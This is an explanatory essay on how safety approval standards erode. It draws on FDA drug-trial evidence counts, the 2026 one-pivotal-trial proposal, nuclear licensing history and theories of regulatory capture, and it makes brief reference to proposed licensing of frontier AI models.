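# How safety approval standards for powerful technologies erode over time

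## What is an approval standard, and when does a change count as erosion?

An approval standard is what an applicant must show, and to whom, before it may build, sell or use a technology. Governments set such standards for products that can kill many people when they fail, such as drugs, medical devices, aircraft, nuclear reactors and ships. A standard, often called a bar, can weaken over time. Regulators face pressure from the companies they oversee and depend on them for information. They may also relax after a long run without accidents, and they answer to governments that change. The subject has drawn new interest because senators, researchers and AI companies have proposed a similar system for the most capable AI models. In late 2026 the United States had no such system, and AI companies there largely followed their own safety policies.

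### Licensing

Under a licensing regime, the law forbids an activity until a public authority permits it, case by case. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, similarly defines a licence as permission for something otherwise illegal. In American drug law, for example, the *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to bring a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The applicant must file full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works, so the burden of proof lies with the company. The Code's atomic energy chapter similarly forbids anyone to make, possess, use or import a nuclear facility without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, apart from one statutory exception.

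The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs but did not require companies to prove that their drugs were safe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep infections, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models much as the United States approves aircraft, cites the episode because it led Congress to pass the 1938 law that first required evidence of safety before sale. That law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required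 clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

Registration is a lighter form of control, in which a company files information so that the government can keep watch. Guha and colleagues compare it to ticking a box, but add that some schemes called registration, such as the one for American pesticides, involve a full review and work as licensing. A government can also let companies act without prior approval and punish those that break the rules. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call licensing the more preventive approach. They would consider requiring a license to develop dangerous AI models as well as to release them, since thieves could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, before its release. But they would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other methods look inadequate.

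### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator makes a false approval when it lets through a product that is too dangerous, and a false rejection when it refuses or delays one that is safe enough. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, gives a drug example of each. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that using Vioxx in place of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. The critics' standard example of a false rejection is beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload. One critic estimated that the late arrival of a single beta-blocker caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find that estimate plausible, but note that it isn't based on a rigorous statistical method and that they know of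 no replication.

False approvals are easier to see than wrongful rejections, and officials know it. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, said that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while the hearings on drugs it had approved were too many to count. *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, an opinion piece from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, quotes him to argue that regulators are too strict. But his remark also makes it harder to explain why standards would erode, because officials who suffer mainly for false approvals ought to become stricter over time. Standards will fall only if other pressures outweigh that fear. Some of these pressures are political, and Carpenter and Ting point out that groups representing patients with a disease may press for faster approval.

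### The five parts of a bar

An approval standard has five parts: the written criterion, the evidence required, who checks that evidence, what is exempt, and enforcement after approval. Any one of them can weaken while the other four stay the same.

The written criterion is the wording in a statute or rule that defines how safe a product must be. American drugs must be "safe" and "effective", terms that leave much to judgement. Criteria are easier to write for a product with a known use. Engineers can design a crash test to mimic common road accidents, but Guha and colleagues argue that comparable tests are hard to design for general AI models because nobody knows the full range of their uses when training ends. A vaguer criterion leaves more room for its meaning to shift without an amendment.

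Regulators can apply the same criterion but require different amounts of evidence. The United States and the European Union require different testing for medical devices, and Grennan and Town used that difference in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* to measure how testing requirements affect the market. Requirements can also change over time. The number of trials supporting a typical new drug in the United States has fallen, although the law still requires safety and effectiveness.

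Somebody then has to check the evidence. For a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design ground and flight tests together, and the agency verifies the results before the company may sell the plane. The agency can use its own engineers or leave part of the work to the manufacturer's staff, which is called delegation. It has returned some aircraft checks to Boeing, for instance, and such a change can leave every safety rule for the aircraft intact. The time allowed for checking matters too. *Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008) recounts that in 1992 Congress arranged for drug companies to pay fees toward the cost of review, and in exchange the FDA would rule on standard applications within 12 months and priority ones within six. The criterion for approval stayed the same, but reviewers now had more funding and deadlines to meet,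 and the net effect on scrutiny depends on which mattered more.

Products that qualify for an exemption never reach the regulator, and companies design products to qualify. When the United States banned exports to China of chips above a performance threshold, Nvidia made slower chips that fell below it. An exemption can also widen even if its wording doesn't change. *Certified Safe* would require approval only for AI models trained with more than some large amount of computation. Guha and colleagues warn that better algorithms keep making smaller models more capable. A threshold that covered every dangerous model when a legislature chose it might miss some within a few years.

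Enforcement after approval attracts the least attention. Guha and colleagues give an example from a related duty, the requirement that sponsors of clinical trials report their results to a federal database. Almost 55% of the trials in one sample were in violation, yet officials shied away from imposing penalties that could run to thousands of dollars a day. For a licence, the main enforcement power is withdrawal. *Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, analyses approval and withdrawal together. In its model, the regulator learns from experiments before approval and from use afterwards, and withdraws the product once enough bad news has accumulated. A regulator that is willing to withdraw a product can approve it on thinner evidence. If that willingness fades, approval becomes riskier even though the evidence required for it hasn't changed. AI developers update their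 models often, so a regulator must also decide which updates need a new licence.

### A simple decision rule

One line of arithmetic can stand for the judgement that a regulator makes when it applies these parts to a product. Let p be the estimated chance that approval leads to serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and B the benefit of approving, in the same units as H. The regulator should approve if

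p × H < B.

Dividing both sides by H gives B/H, the highest chance of harm that the regulator should accept. If B = 1 and H = 10,000, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A product with an estimated 1 in 20,000 chance of harm passes because its expected harm is 0.5, which is less than the benefit of 1. A product with a 1 in 5,000 chance fails because its expected harm is 2. Real regulators have more options, such as waiting for another trial or approving a product for a small group of users, but this rule is enough to show where pressure acts.

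Each of the common explanations for a falling bar involves a change either in the terms of this rule or in the person who applies it:

- Industry influence changes the weights that the regulator puts on B and H, so that a delayed product seems costlier and an injured stranger less so.
- The applicant's superior knowledge biases p, because the applicant chooses much of what to test and how to present it.
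- Past success lowers p, whether or not the technology has become any safer.
- Rivalry between companies or countries raises B, since coming second now counts as a loss.
- A change of government replaces the person who weighs the terms.

Because the terms multiply and divide one another, modest changes can combine into a large one. Suppose rivalry raises B by a quarter, to 1.25, industry influence lowers H by a fifth, to 8,000, and the applicant's tests understate p by a fifth. The limit on the estimated chance is then 1 in 6,400, which corresponds to a true chance of about 1 in 5,100. The regulator accepts nearly twice the risk it used to, although no term has changed by more than a quarter.

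Carpenter and Ting analyse a related rule in a formal model. A firm has private information about how promising its product is. It can run up to two public experiments, each of which succeeds or fails, and then applies for approval or gives up. The regulator gains x − k from an approved product, where x is the product's quality and k is her threshold, and gains nothing if she rejects it. She therefore approves when she expects x to exceed k. A promising product becomes acceptable to her after one success, and a less promising one after two. In the model's solution, approved products are often exactly at the threshold. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but she cannot screen out those just below standard. If k falls, she should expect weaker applications as well as weaker approvals, because firms anticipate her decision when they choose what to develop and submit.

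The regulator in that model can observe the experiments. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) also models approval as based on observable and unbiased experiments. When the applicant runs the tests and the regulator sees only a report, neither condition is guaranteed, and the regulator may apply the rule correctly to a wrong value of p.

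### Erosion and its legitimate neighbours

An approval standard erodes when it comes to provide less protection and neither new knowledge nor an open decision to accept more risk explains the change. The definition makes these two exceptions because a standard can be too strict. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour licensing in principle, warn that premature rules for AI could become fixed in the wrong form and impose excessive burdens. Some later loosening of such rules would be a correction rather than erosion.

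Regulators can have good reason to relax a standard when they learn more about the risk. In 2010 the announcement of a synthetic life form led to a congressional hearing and to fears that amateurs would build biological weapons at home. Guha and colleagues recall that the predicted disasters did not happen, and that a Wilson Center study found most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. If Congress had imposed a strict licence on home laboratories that year, the study would have been a fair reason to relax it, because it examined what amateurs could do. The absence of attacks would have been a much weaker reason, because disasters can be rare even when the risk is too high. If every product a regulator approves carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, ten times the limit in the worked example, a hundred approvals in a row will still pass without a disaster about 90% of the time.

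A legislature may also keep its estimate of p unchanged but decide that the benefit justifies more risk, for instance for patients who have no other treatment. This political choice is legitimate if the people making it admit that they are accepting more risk.

Outsiders can rarely see a regulator's estimate of p or the weights behind its decision. They can often answer four questions from the public record:

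1. Did the regulator publish new evidence before it changed the standard?
2. Did it state its reasons, including any extra risk it was accepting?
3. Did the change come just before a decision that it made easier?
4. Can a later regulator or legislature reverse it?

The first two questions matter most because they cover the two legitimate reasons for lowering a standard. If the answer to both is no, the change should be presumed to be erosion. Timing is weaker evidence. Pending applications often reveal that a rule is badly drafted, so a change made while one is pending can be innocent, but it is hard to defend without published evidence or reasons. Reversibility affects how much harm a mistake will do, but it is little evidence of motive. A temporary waiver can lapse, while a permanent exemption is harder to undo because companies and customers soon depend on it.

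The 1992 deadlines for drug reviews are a mixed case under these questions. Congress set them in public and for a stated purpose, the prompt approval of useful medicines, so the change looks like an open decision. Congress could legally reverse it, though its 1997 revision shortened the standard review further. It is less clear that Congress openly accepted more false approvals in exchange for speed. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind the model above, traced flaws in the drug-review system to this legislation, according to Harvard Magazine. To the extent that the deadlines produced errors that Congress never weighed, that part of the fall in protection was erosion.

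Some erosion happens without a decision, so the four questions don't apply to it. A computation threshold may go out of date, or officials may stop collecting fines, without anyone announcing it. An outsider then has to measure the protection itself, by counting how many dangerous products the rule still covers or how often a violation leads to a penalty.

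## Do approval standards really fall over time?

American drug approval is the best place to check whether standards fall, because the FDA keeps a file on every decision and researchers can count the trials in it. The FDA now approves the typical new drug on the basis of fewer trials than it did in the 1990s. But the decline is uneven, and standards in drug and nuclear regulation have also risen steeply at times.

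### Counting the trials

American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and for decades the FDA took this to mean at least two well-controlled clinical trials. Regulators call the trials that matter most to a decision "pivotal". In *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020) used FDA review files to count the pivotal trials for new drugs approved in 1995–1997, 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. They found 795 pivotal trials for 273 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms), which the FDA had approved for 339 uses. They also recorded the design, size and length of each trial.

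Among approvals with complete records, the share with at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 60.3% in 2005–2007 and 52.8% in 2015–2017. Most of the drop came in the first decade, and the later drop is small enough to be chance. The share of approvals that relied entirely on trials without a comparison group rose from 4% to 17%. Such trials make it hard to tell whether patients would have improved anyway. But trials also became longer, and the share of approvals with at least one trial of six months or more rose from 26% to 46%.

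Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, give the same percentages (80.6% and 52.8%) and numbers of approvals (124 and 106), so the two papers should count as one measurement. Darrow and colleagues add the wider history of drug regulation and conclude that the FDA has come to accept less data and more surrogate measures. A surrogate is a biological marker, such as blood sugar level, that researchers expect to predict a benefit to the patient. Zhang and colleagues' figures only partly support the point about surrogates. More individual trials used them, but the share of approvals that relied on surrogates alone did not change significantly.

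More recent counts suggest that the fall has continued. BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, reported that more than half of 49 new medicines in 2020 reached the market with one pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024. The number of studies per approval declined, and since 2017 the most common number has been one. Kaplan counted all linked studies, not just pivotal ones, so his figures can't be used to extend the earlier series.

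### Where the fall happened

From the late 1980s, the FDA and Congress created programs to speed up drugs for serious illnesses, especially those without a good treatment. Fast Track began in 1988, Priority Review and Accelerated Approval in 1992, and Breakthrough Therapy in 2012. Some change the evidence required. For example, Accelerated Approval allows surrogate measures, and Fast Track allows a single trial. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the share of new drugs that used at least one program rose from 34.6% in 1995–1997 to 64.2% in 2015–2017. Darrow and colleagues report that 48 of 59 new drugs, or 81%, used at least one in 2018.

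Zhang and colleagues compared approvals inside these programs with approvals on the standard pathway:

| Evidence behind each approval | Special programs, 1995–1997 | Special programs, 2015–2017 | Standard pathway, 1995–1997 | Standard pathway, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pivotal trials | 75.0% | 38.1% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| At least one trial of six months or more | 50.0% | 50.8% | 17.4% | 39.5% |
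| Only trials without a comparison group | 12.5% | 27.0% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Median number of patients in all pivotal trials | 618 | 404 | 805 | 1,740 |

On the standard pathway, the drop from 82.7% to 74.4% could be due to chance. The number of patients more than doubled and trials became longer, so in those respects the pathway became more demanding. But the share of trials that compared the new drug with an existing treatment fell from 45.9% to 35.2%, and without that comparison even a large, careful trial may not show whether the drug is better than the one patients already take. The share that measured clinical outcomes, such as survival or hospital stays, also fell, from 50.2% to 27.2%.

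The table can also be used to separate the spread of special programs from the change within them. If the programs had spread as they did but the share of approvals with two trials had stayed at its 1990s level within each group, special programs and standard pathway, about 78% of all approvals in 2015–2017 would still have had two trials. If that share had fallen in both groups as it did but the programs had not spread, the figure would have been about 65%. The actual figure was 53%. The spread of the programs therefore lowered the figure mostly because the programs' evidence was weakening at the same time.

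Some of this has an innocent explanation. Rare diseases rose from 12.7% to 38.1% of approvals, and a company may not find enough patients with a rare disease for two trials. Lawmakers and the FDA also created the programs openly, to get treatments to seriously ill people sooner. Knowingly accepting less evidence for those patients isn't erosion as defined here.

But the programs are now used beyond that purpose. Zhang and colleagues note their rapid spread in precision medicine, which aims drugs at narrow groups of patients, and say that some of these uses may not meet the usual definition of an unmet need. Doctors also prescribe some of the drugs far more widely than the original approval covered. Nobody openly decided that four in five new drugs should qualify for special treatment. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the FDA issued safety warnings after approval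 more often for drugs from two of the programs, Accelerated Approval and Priority Review. This could mean that approving drugs on less evidence let more risk through, although drugs for grave illnesses may be riskier however many trials they have.

### The one-trial default of 2026

Since 1997, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one well-controlled trial instead of two if there is also "confirmatory evidence", which can come from animal studies, related drugs or knowledge of how the drug works in the body. The FDA used this power case by case. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. They announced the change in a medical journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026).

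Prasad and Makary argued that the two-trial rule dated from a time when scientists understood much less about how drugs work. Companies now choose drugs for their effect on a known biological target, and the FDA can check whether that effect appears. A pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years, so dropping one would bring drugs to market sooner and might weaken the case for high prices. They also pointed out that a second trial adds little if both are badly designed, for example by comparing the new drug with a treatment that doctors no longer use. Reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. The FDA could still demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism was unclear or its effects short-lived, or when the first trial had a flaw.

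Requiring two trials instead of one makes a useless drug much less likely to pass by luck. By convention, a single trial has a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of making a useless drug look effective. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 1 in 1,600 (40 × 40). Prasad and Makary express these odds as 250 and 6 in 10,000.

The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on what companies test. Suppose they test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug. With one trial, 2.5 useless drugs and 90 effective ones pass on average, so 2.7% of approved drugs are useless. With two trials, 0.06 useless drugs and 81 effective ones pass, which lowers the useless share to below 0.1% but rejects nine more drugs that work. Prasad and Makary may be right that companies now test fewer useless drugs. But on these figures, useless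 candidates would have to become about 36 times rarer for one trial to give as low a share of useless approvals as two.

That calculation leaves out the confirmatory evidence, and much of the dispute is about how good that evidence is. To match a second trial, it would have to rule out 39 of every 40 useless drugs that passed the first. If it ruled out only half, 1 useless drug in 80 would get through, twenty times as many as with two trials. Regulators know roughly how often a well-run trial misleads by chance, but they have no comparable figure for arguments based on how a drug works.

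A single trial can also be made stricter. Makary told STAT, in *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, that one well-designed trial could have the same statistical power as two. A large trial that allows only a 1 in 1,600 chance of a false positive does give the same protection against lucky results as two trials. But a larger trial doesn't correct a flaw in how researchers chose patients or measured results. An independent second trial is more likely to expose such a flaw.

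Critics objected to both the change and how it was made. Aaron Kesselheim, one of Darrow's co-authors, called it "self disempowerment" when STAT reported the plan in December 2025. The FDA could already accept one trial where two were impractical, so he thought the new default only lowered its expectations. Two people in the FDA's drug center told STAT that reviewers feared losing the ability to ask for more evidence. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led that center, later gave the change as one of his reasons for leaving, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked what data the decision was based on and whether anyone else had taken part in it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, noted that the article predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence.

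Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, was more sympathetic. He told Al-Faruque that over half of approvals already relied on one trial with supporting evidence, and that the other factors in the article were reasonable. His main worry was that a short journal article couldn't explain such a policy properly. The International Bar Association's *FDA’s Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* makes a similar complaint on legal grounds. FDA rules require the agency to publish a draft of any major new policy and invite comments, and the one-trial default was plainly a major policy.

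Makary and Prasad gave their reasons in public, which counts in their favour. But they denied that the FDA was relaxing its standards, so nobody can defend the change as an open decision to accept more risk. Its defenders have to argue that new knowledge makes up for the missing second trial. Makary and Prasad support this with a general argument and the example of the leukaemia drug imatinib, whose effect on death rates is visible in national cancer data. A better test would compare how drugs approved on one trial and drugs approved on two have performed since, but their article doesn't include this comparison.

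Both men had left the FDA by mid-May 2026, according to BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces fresh uncertainty* (2026). In June the agency published a revised draft of its guidance on substantial evidence. The draft presents one trial plus confirmatory evidence as a routine route to approval but does not call it the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). Companies can pair an ordinary trial with strong outside evidence, or a "highly persuasive" trial with early clinical data. The second option calls for outcomes such as survival and for unusually strong statistical results.

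Another legal analysis, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets the draft as requiring confirmatory evidence strong enough to substitute for a second trial. If reviewers enforce that, protection need not fall much. But the analysis also suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify omitting one, so busy reviewers may ask for one less often.

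In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disavowed some of the policies that Makary and Prasad had announced in journals. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that his letter covered articles on cancer cell therapies and rare diseases, but not the one-trial article. In late August the FDA's page for *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) still marked the guidance as a draft, not for implementation. The announced one-trial default had therefore not become formal policy, though one-trial approval was already common.

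The same officials had also tried to raise some standards. They promised tougher requirements for vaccines and wanted a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, in which the comparison group would have sham surgery. After they left, the FDA agreed to review that therapy using the existing data, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*.

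### When standards rose

A count that starts in 1995 begins when approval standards were already high. The 1962 amendments had raised them by requiring substantial evidence that a drug works, and the requirement also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA had outside experts review the effectiveness of thousands of products it had approved since 1938 for safety alone, and then removed many of them from the market. A series that began in 1950 would show a steep rise in standards before any decline.

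Safety rules for nuclear power also tightened over most of the 1970s. At the start of the decade, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and licensed them. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental damage properly before granting a licence. After long public hearings, the commission adopted stricter rules for emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

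In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged the plant's safety systems, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to write stricter fire rules. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the decade's worst accident, led to further requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Much of the tightening came before Three Mile Island, as a result of courts, public opposition and the change of regulator. The stricter standards also lasted, and the current overhaul of nuclear licensing began more than four decades after that accident.

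Daniel Carpenter argues that regulators resist pressure to relax standards because they want to protect their reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, he traces the agency's power to its reputation with Congress, doctors, companies and the public. Wrongly approving a drug damages that reputation more than wrongly rejecting one, because the victims are easier to see. Officials can also be rewarded for caution. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide's American application and asked for more evidence, became a national hero.

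Concern for its reputation can make an agency stricter or more lenient, depending on which mistakes its critics can see. The theory therefore fits the falling trial counts only once the victims of delay become visible too. In 1988 AIDS patients demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters for faster access to experimental drugs, and they could say in public that waiting might kill them. Special programs for people with serious illnesses followed, and the evidence behind approvals weakened most in those programs.

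### Steady decline or a cycle?

The longer record looks more like a cycle than a steady decline. Congress tightens the standards after a disaster, and exceptions accumulate over the following decades. The poisonings of 1937 led to the 1938 law, and thalidomide led to the 1962 amendments. Relaxation came much more slowly. Fast Track arrived a quarter of a century after the 1962 amendments, and Congress wrote the one-trial route into law a decade after that.

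The cycle doesn't restore every part of the approval standard, however. In 2007, after the 2004 withdrawal of Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA new powers to order safety studies and restrict the use of drugs already on sale. This strengthened enforcement after approval, but the share of new drugs with two pivotal trials did not recover. The law has required substantial evidence since 1962, with an explicit one-trial route since 1997, but the amount of evidence that usually meets this requirement has shrunk, mostly without changes to the statute.

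Nuclear power fits the cycle less well, because its rules tightened before the worst accident and then stayed tight for a long time. One possible reason they stayed tight is that American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after 1979, so fewer companies had an immediate reason to seek exceptions. The FDA, by contrast, approves dozens of new drugs a year, and each gives its maker a chance to argue for a little less evidence.

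A cycle also needs a disaster that people can recognise, and approving drugs on less evidence may never produce one. Pivotal trials mainly test whether a drug works. A drug that poisons its users can cause a scandal, but when a drug doesn't work, the patient gets worse as they would have without it, so doctors and families have little reason to blame the approval. The fear of visible mistakes that Carpenter describes therefore does much less to stop officials from approving useless drugs, and no accident is likely to prompt Congress to correct such mistakes.

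## How do regulated companies gain influence over their regulator?

Patients who take a useless drug rarely learn that they lost anything, but the company that sells it knows how much the approval was worth. The economist George Stigler built a general theory on this kind of imbalance in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971).

### Why small groups win

Stigler started from the power to compel, which governments have and companies lack. A government can tax, block imports and decide who may practise a trade. He claimed that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He argued that voters allow this because few people have reason to study a rule that costs each of them little, while an industry with a lot at stake will pay for lobbying and campaign contributions. A politician who turns down ten large industries can expect them to back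 a rival, and the people protected by the refusal will hardly notice.

One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which he estimated cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per American. The limit was worth $2.5 billion a year to the industry, which would be $25 million for each company if a hundred companies shared it equally. A company will hire many lobbyists to protect that much money, while hardly anyone will study trade policy to save $25.

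The oil refiners preferred import limits because a cash subsidy would have attracted new firms to share it. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his theory. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. Stigler compared the states and found stricter limits where railroads hauled freight over shorter distances and so faced more competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He also tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing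 laws earlier, but admitted that the results were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

The theory fits safety approval in one important respect. The applicant can organise, but the people a dangerous product will injure can't, because they don't know in advance who they are. The AIDS patients who protested outside the FDA did organise, but like applicants, they wanted faster decisions.

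### What counts as capture

Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, but it has become the standard reference for the idea. Critics now bring the charge against almost any regulator that fails. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, tried to turn it into a claim that evidence can confirm or refute. They define capture as the process, or the result, by which an industry's own intent and action repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Anyone who alleges capture then has to provide:

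1. an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry acted on purpose to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that researchers could define the public interest using the statutes Congress has passed. This is manageable for approval standards, because the statute usually states what approval is meant to protect.

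It is hard to show that a company intended to capture its regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that it proves only what one interested observer expected. They accept that their strict standard of proof will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations of capture are more common.

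They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rules or entirely new ones. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common. The difference affects the remedy, because abolishing a weakly captured agency would remove protection that still works.

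### Weaker rules and higher barriers

Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and contrast it with corrosive capture, in which companies get rules written, applied or enforced less strictly than the statute or the public interest requires. Corrosive capture directly lowers approval standards, and they think most of the recent alarm about capture concerns this kind.

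Entry-barrier capture can fail the public even when the regulator looks strict, judged by the number and cost of its tests. If the required tests for a product cost $50 million, an established company that sells a million units spends $50 per unit, while a newcomer that sells 20,000 spends $2,500. This gives the established company a reason to defend the tests whether or not they detect the worst dangers. If the newcomer has a safer design, the cost keeps it off the market and customers continue to use the older product.

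The economist Sam Peltzman argues in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) that large companies bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do, even if the requirement is good for health on balance.

But an advantage for large companies doesn't prove capture. Another economist, W. Kip Viscusi, noticed that large companies stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have survived because of inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing any American law. A barrier that only raises prices costs the public money but doesn't make anyone less safe. A barrier erodes an approval standard when it keeps safer products out or keeps the regulator focused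 on the wrong tests.

### Jobs after government

Regulators' skills are often worth most to the companies they regulate. Another chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* argues that officials who want to keep their career options open therefore find it hard not to cater to industry. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators went through this "revolving door" and registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. But this count can't show whether the prospect of leaving changed their decisions as regulators.

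In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied whether examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office favor firms that might hire them. Patent examiners approve or refuse applications, as safety regulators do, and some later work for firms whose applications they judged. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. They were also more lenient toward other likely employers, and the effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. The leniency seems to have lowered patent quality, measured by how often later patents cited the ones granted.

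An ambitious official can also impress prospective employers by being tough. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It compared their later careers with signs of aggressive enforcement, such as whether the agency had named the chief executive as a defendant. The prospect of private work was generally associated with tougher enforcement, though there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

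Both findings can be right because the employers want different things. A law firm that defends companies against the commission needs people who can win such cases, and a government lawyer can demonstrate that skill by winning them. A patent applicant wants its application approved. Approval of drugs, aircraft and reactors looks more like patent approval, since an official who finds a hidden flaw shows skill but also delays a possible employer's product. Neither study measured safety, and officials who later join industry may have differed from their colleagues from the start.

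### Money, goodwill and the legislature

An agency funded by fees is most vulnerable to industry influence when the companies that pay them can switch to another regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American banks could choose among several federal regulators by changing their legal form. According to Kwak, one of these regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision, seemed to court fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax regulation. It let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection so that the company looked sounder than it was. Drug companies also help pay for the FDA's reviews of their products, but they can't take an American application to another regulator.

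Companies can use threats as well as money. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but gives way for fear of legal or political retaliation. Outsiders may find no trace of this influence, because it requires no bribe or job offer and the threat can work without being carried out.

Political retaliation usually goes through the legislature, which writes the agency's statute, sets its budget and questions its officials. Stigler thought it pointless to scold the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads, because commissioners respond to whoever supports them politically. If an industry gets its wishes written into the statute, even an honest agency has to carry them out. Carpenter and Moss are slower to describe deregulation as capture when elected politicians decide on it, because voters can remove those politicians. A regulator, by contrast,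 can quietly weaken a rule without asking voters or their representatives.

### Shared outlook

Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to share its outlook. Kwak calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. He draws on experiments in psychology and economics. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they were assigned to platoons at random. In another, players in a bargaining game offered more money to those whom researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz.

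Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and explained that they worked for the institution's regular government supervisor.

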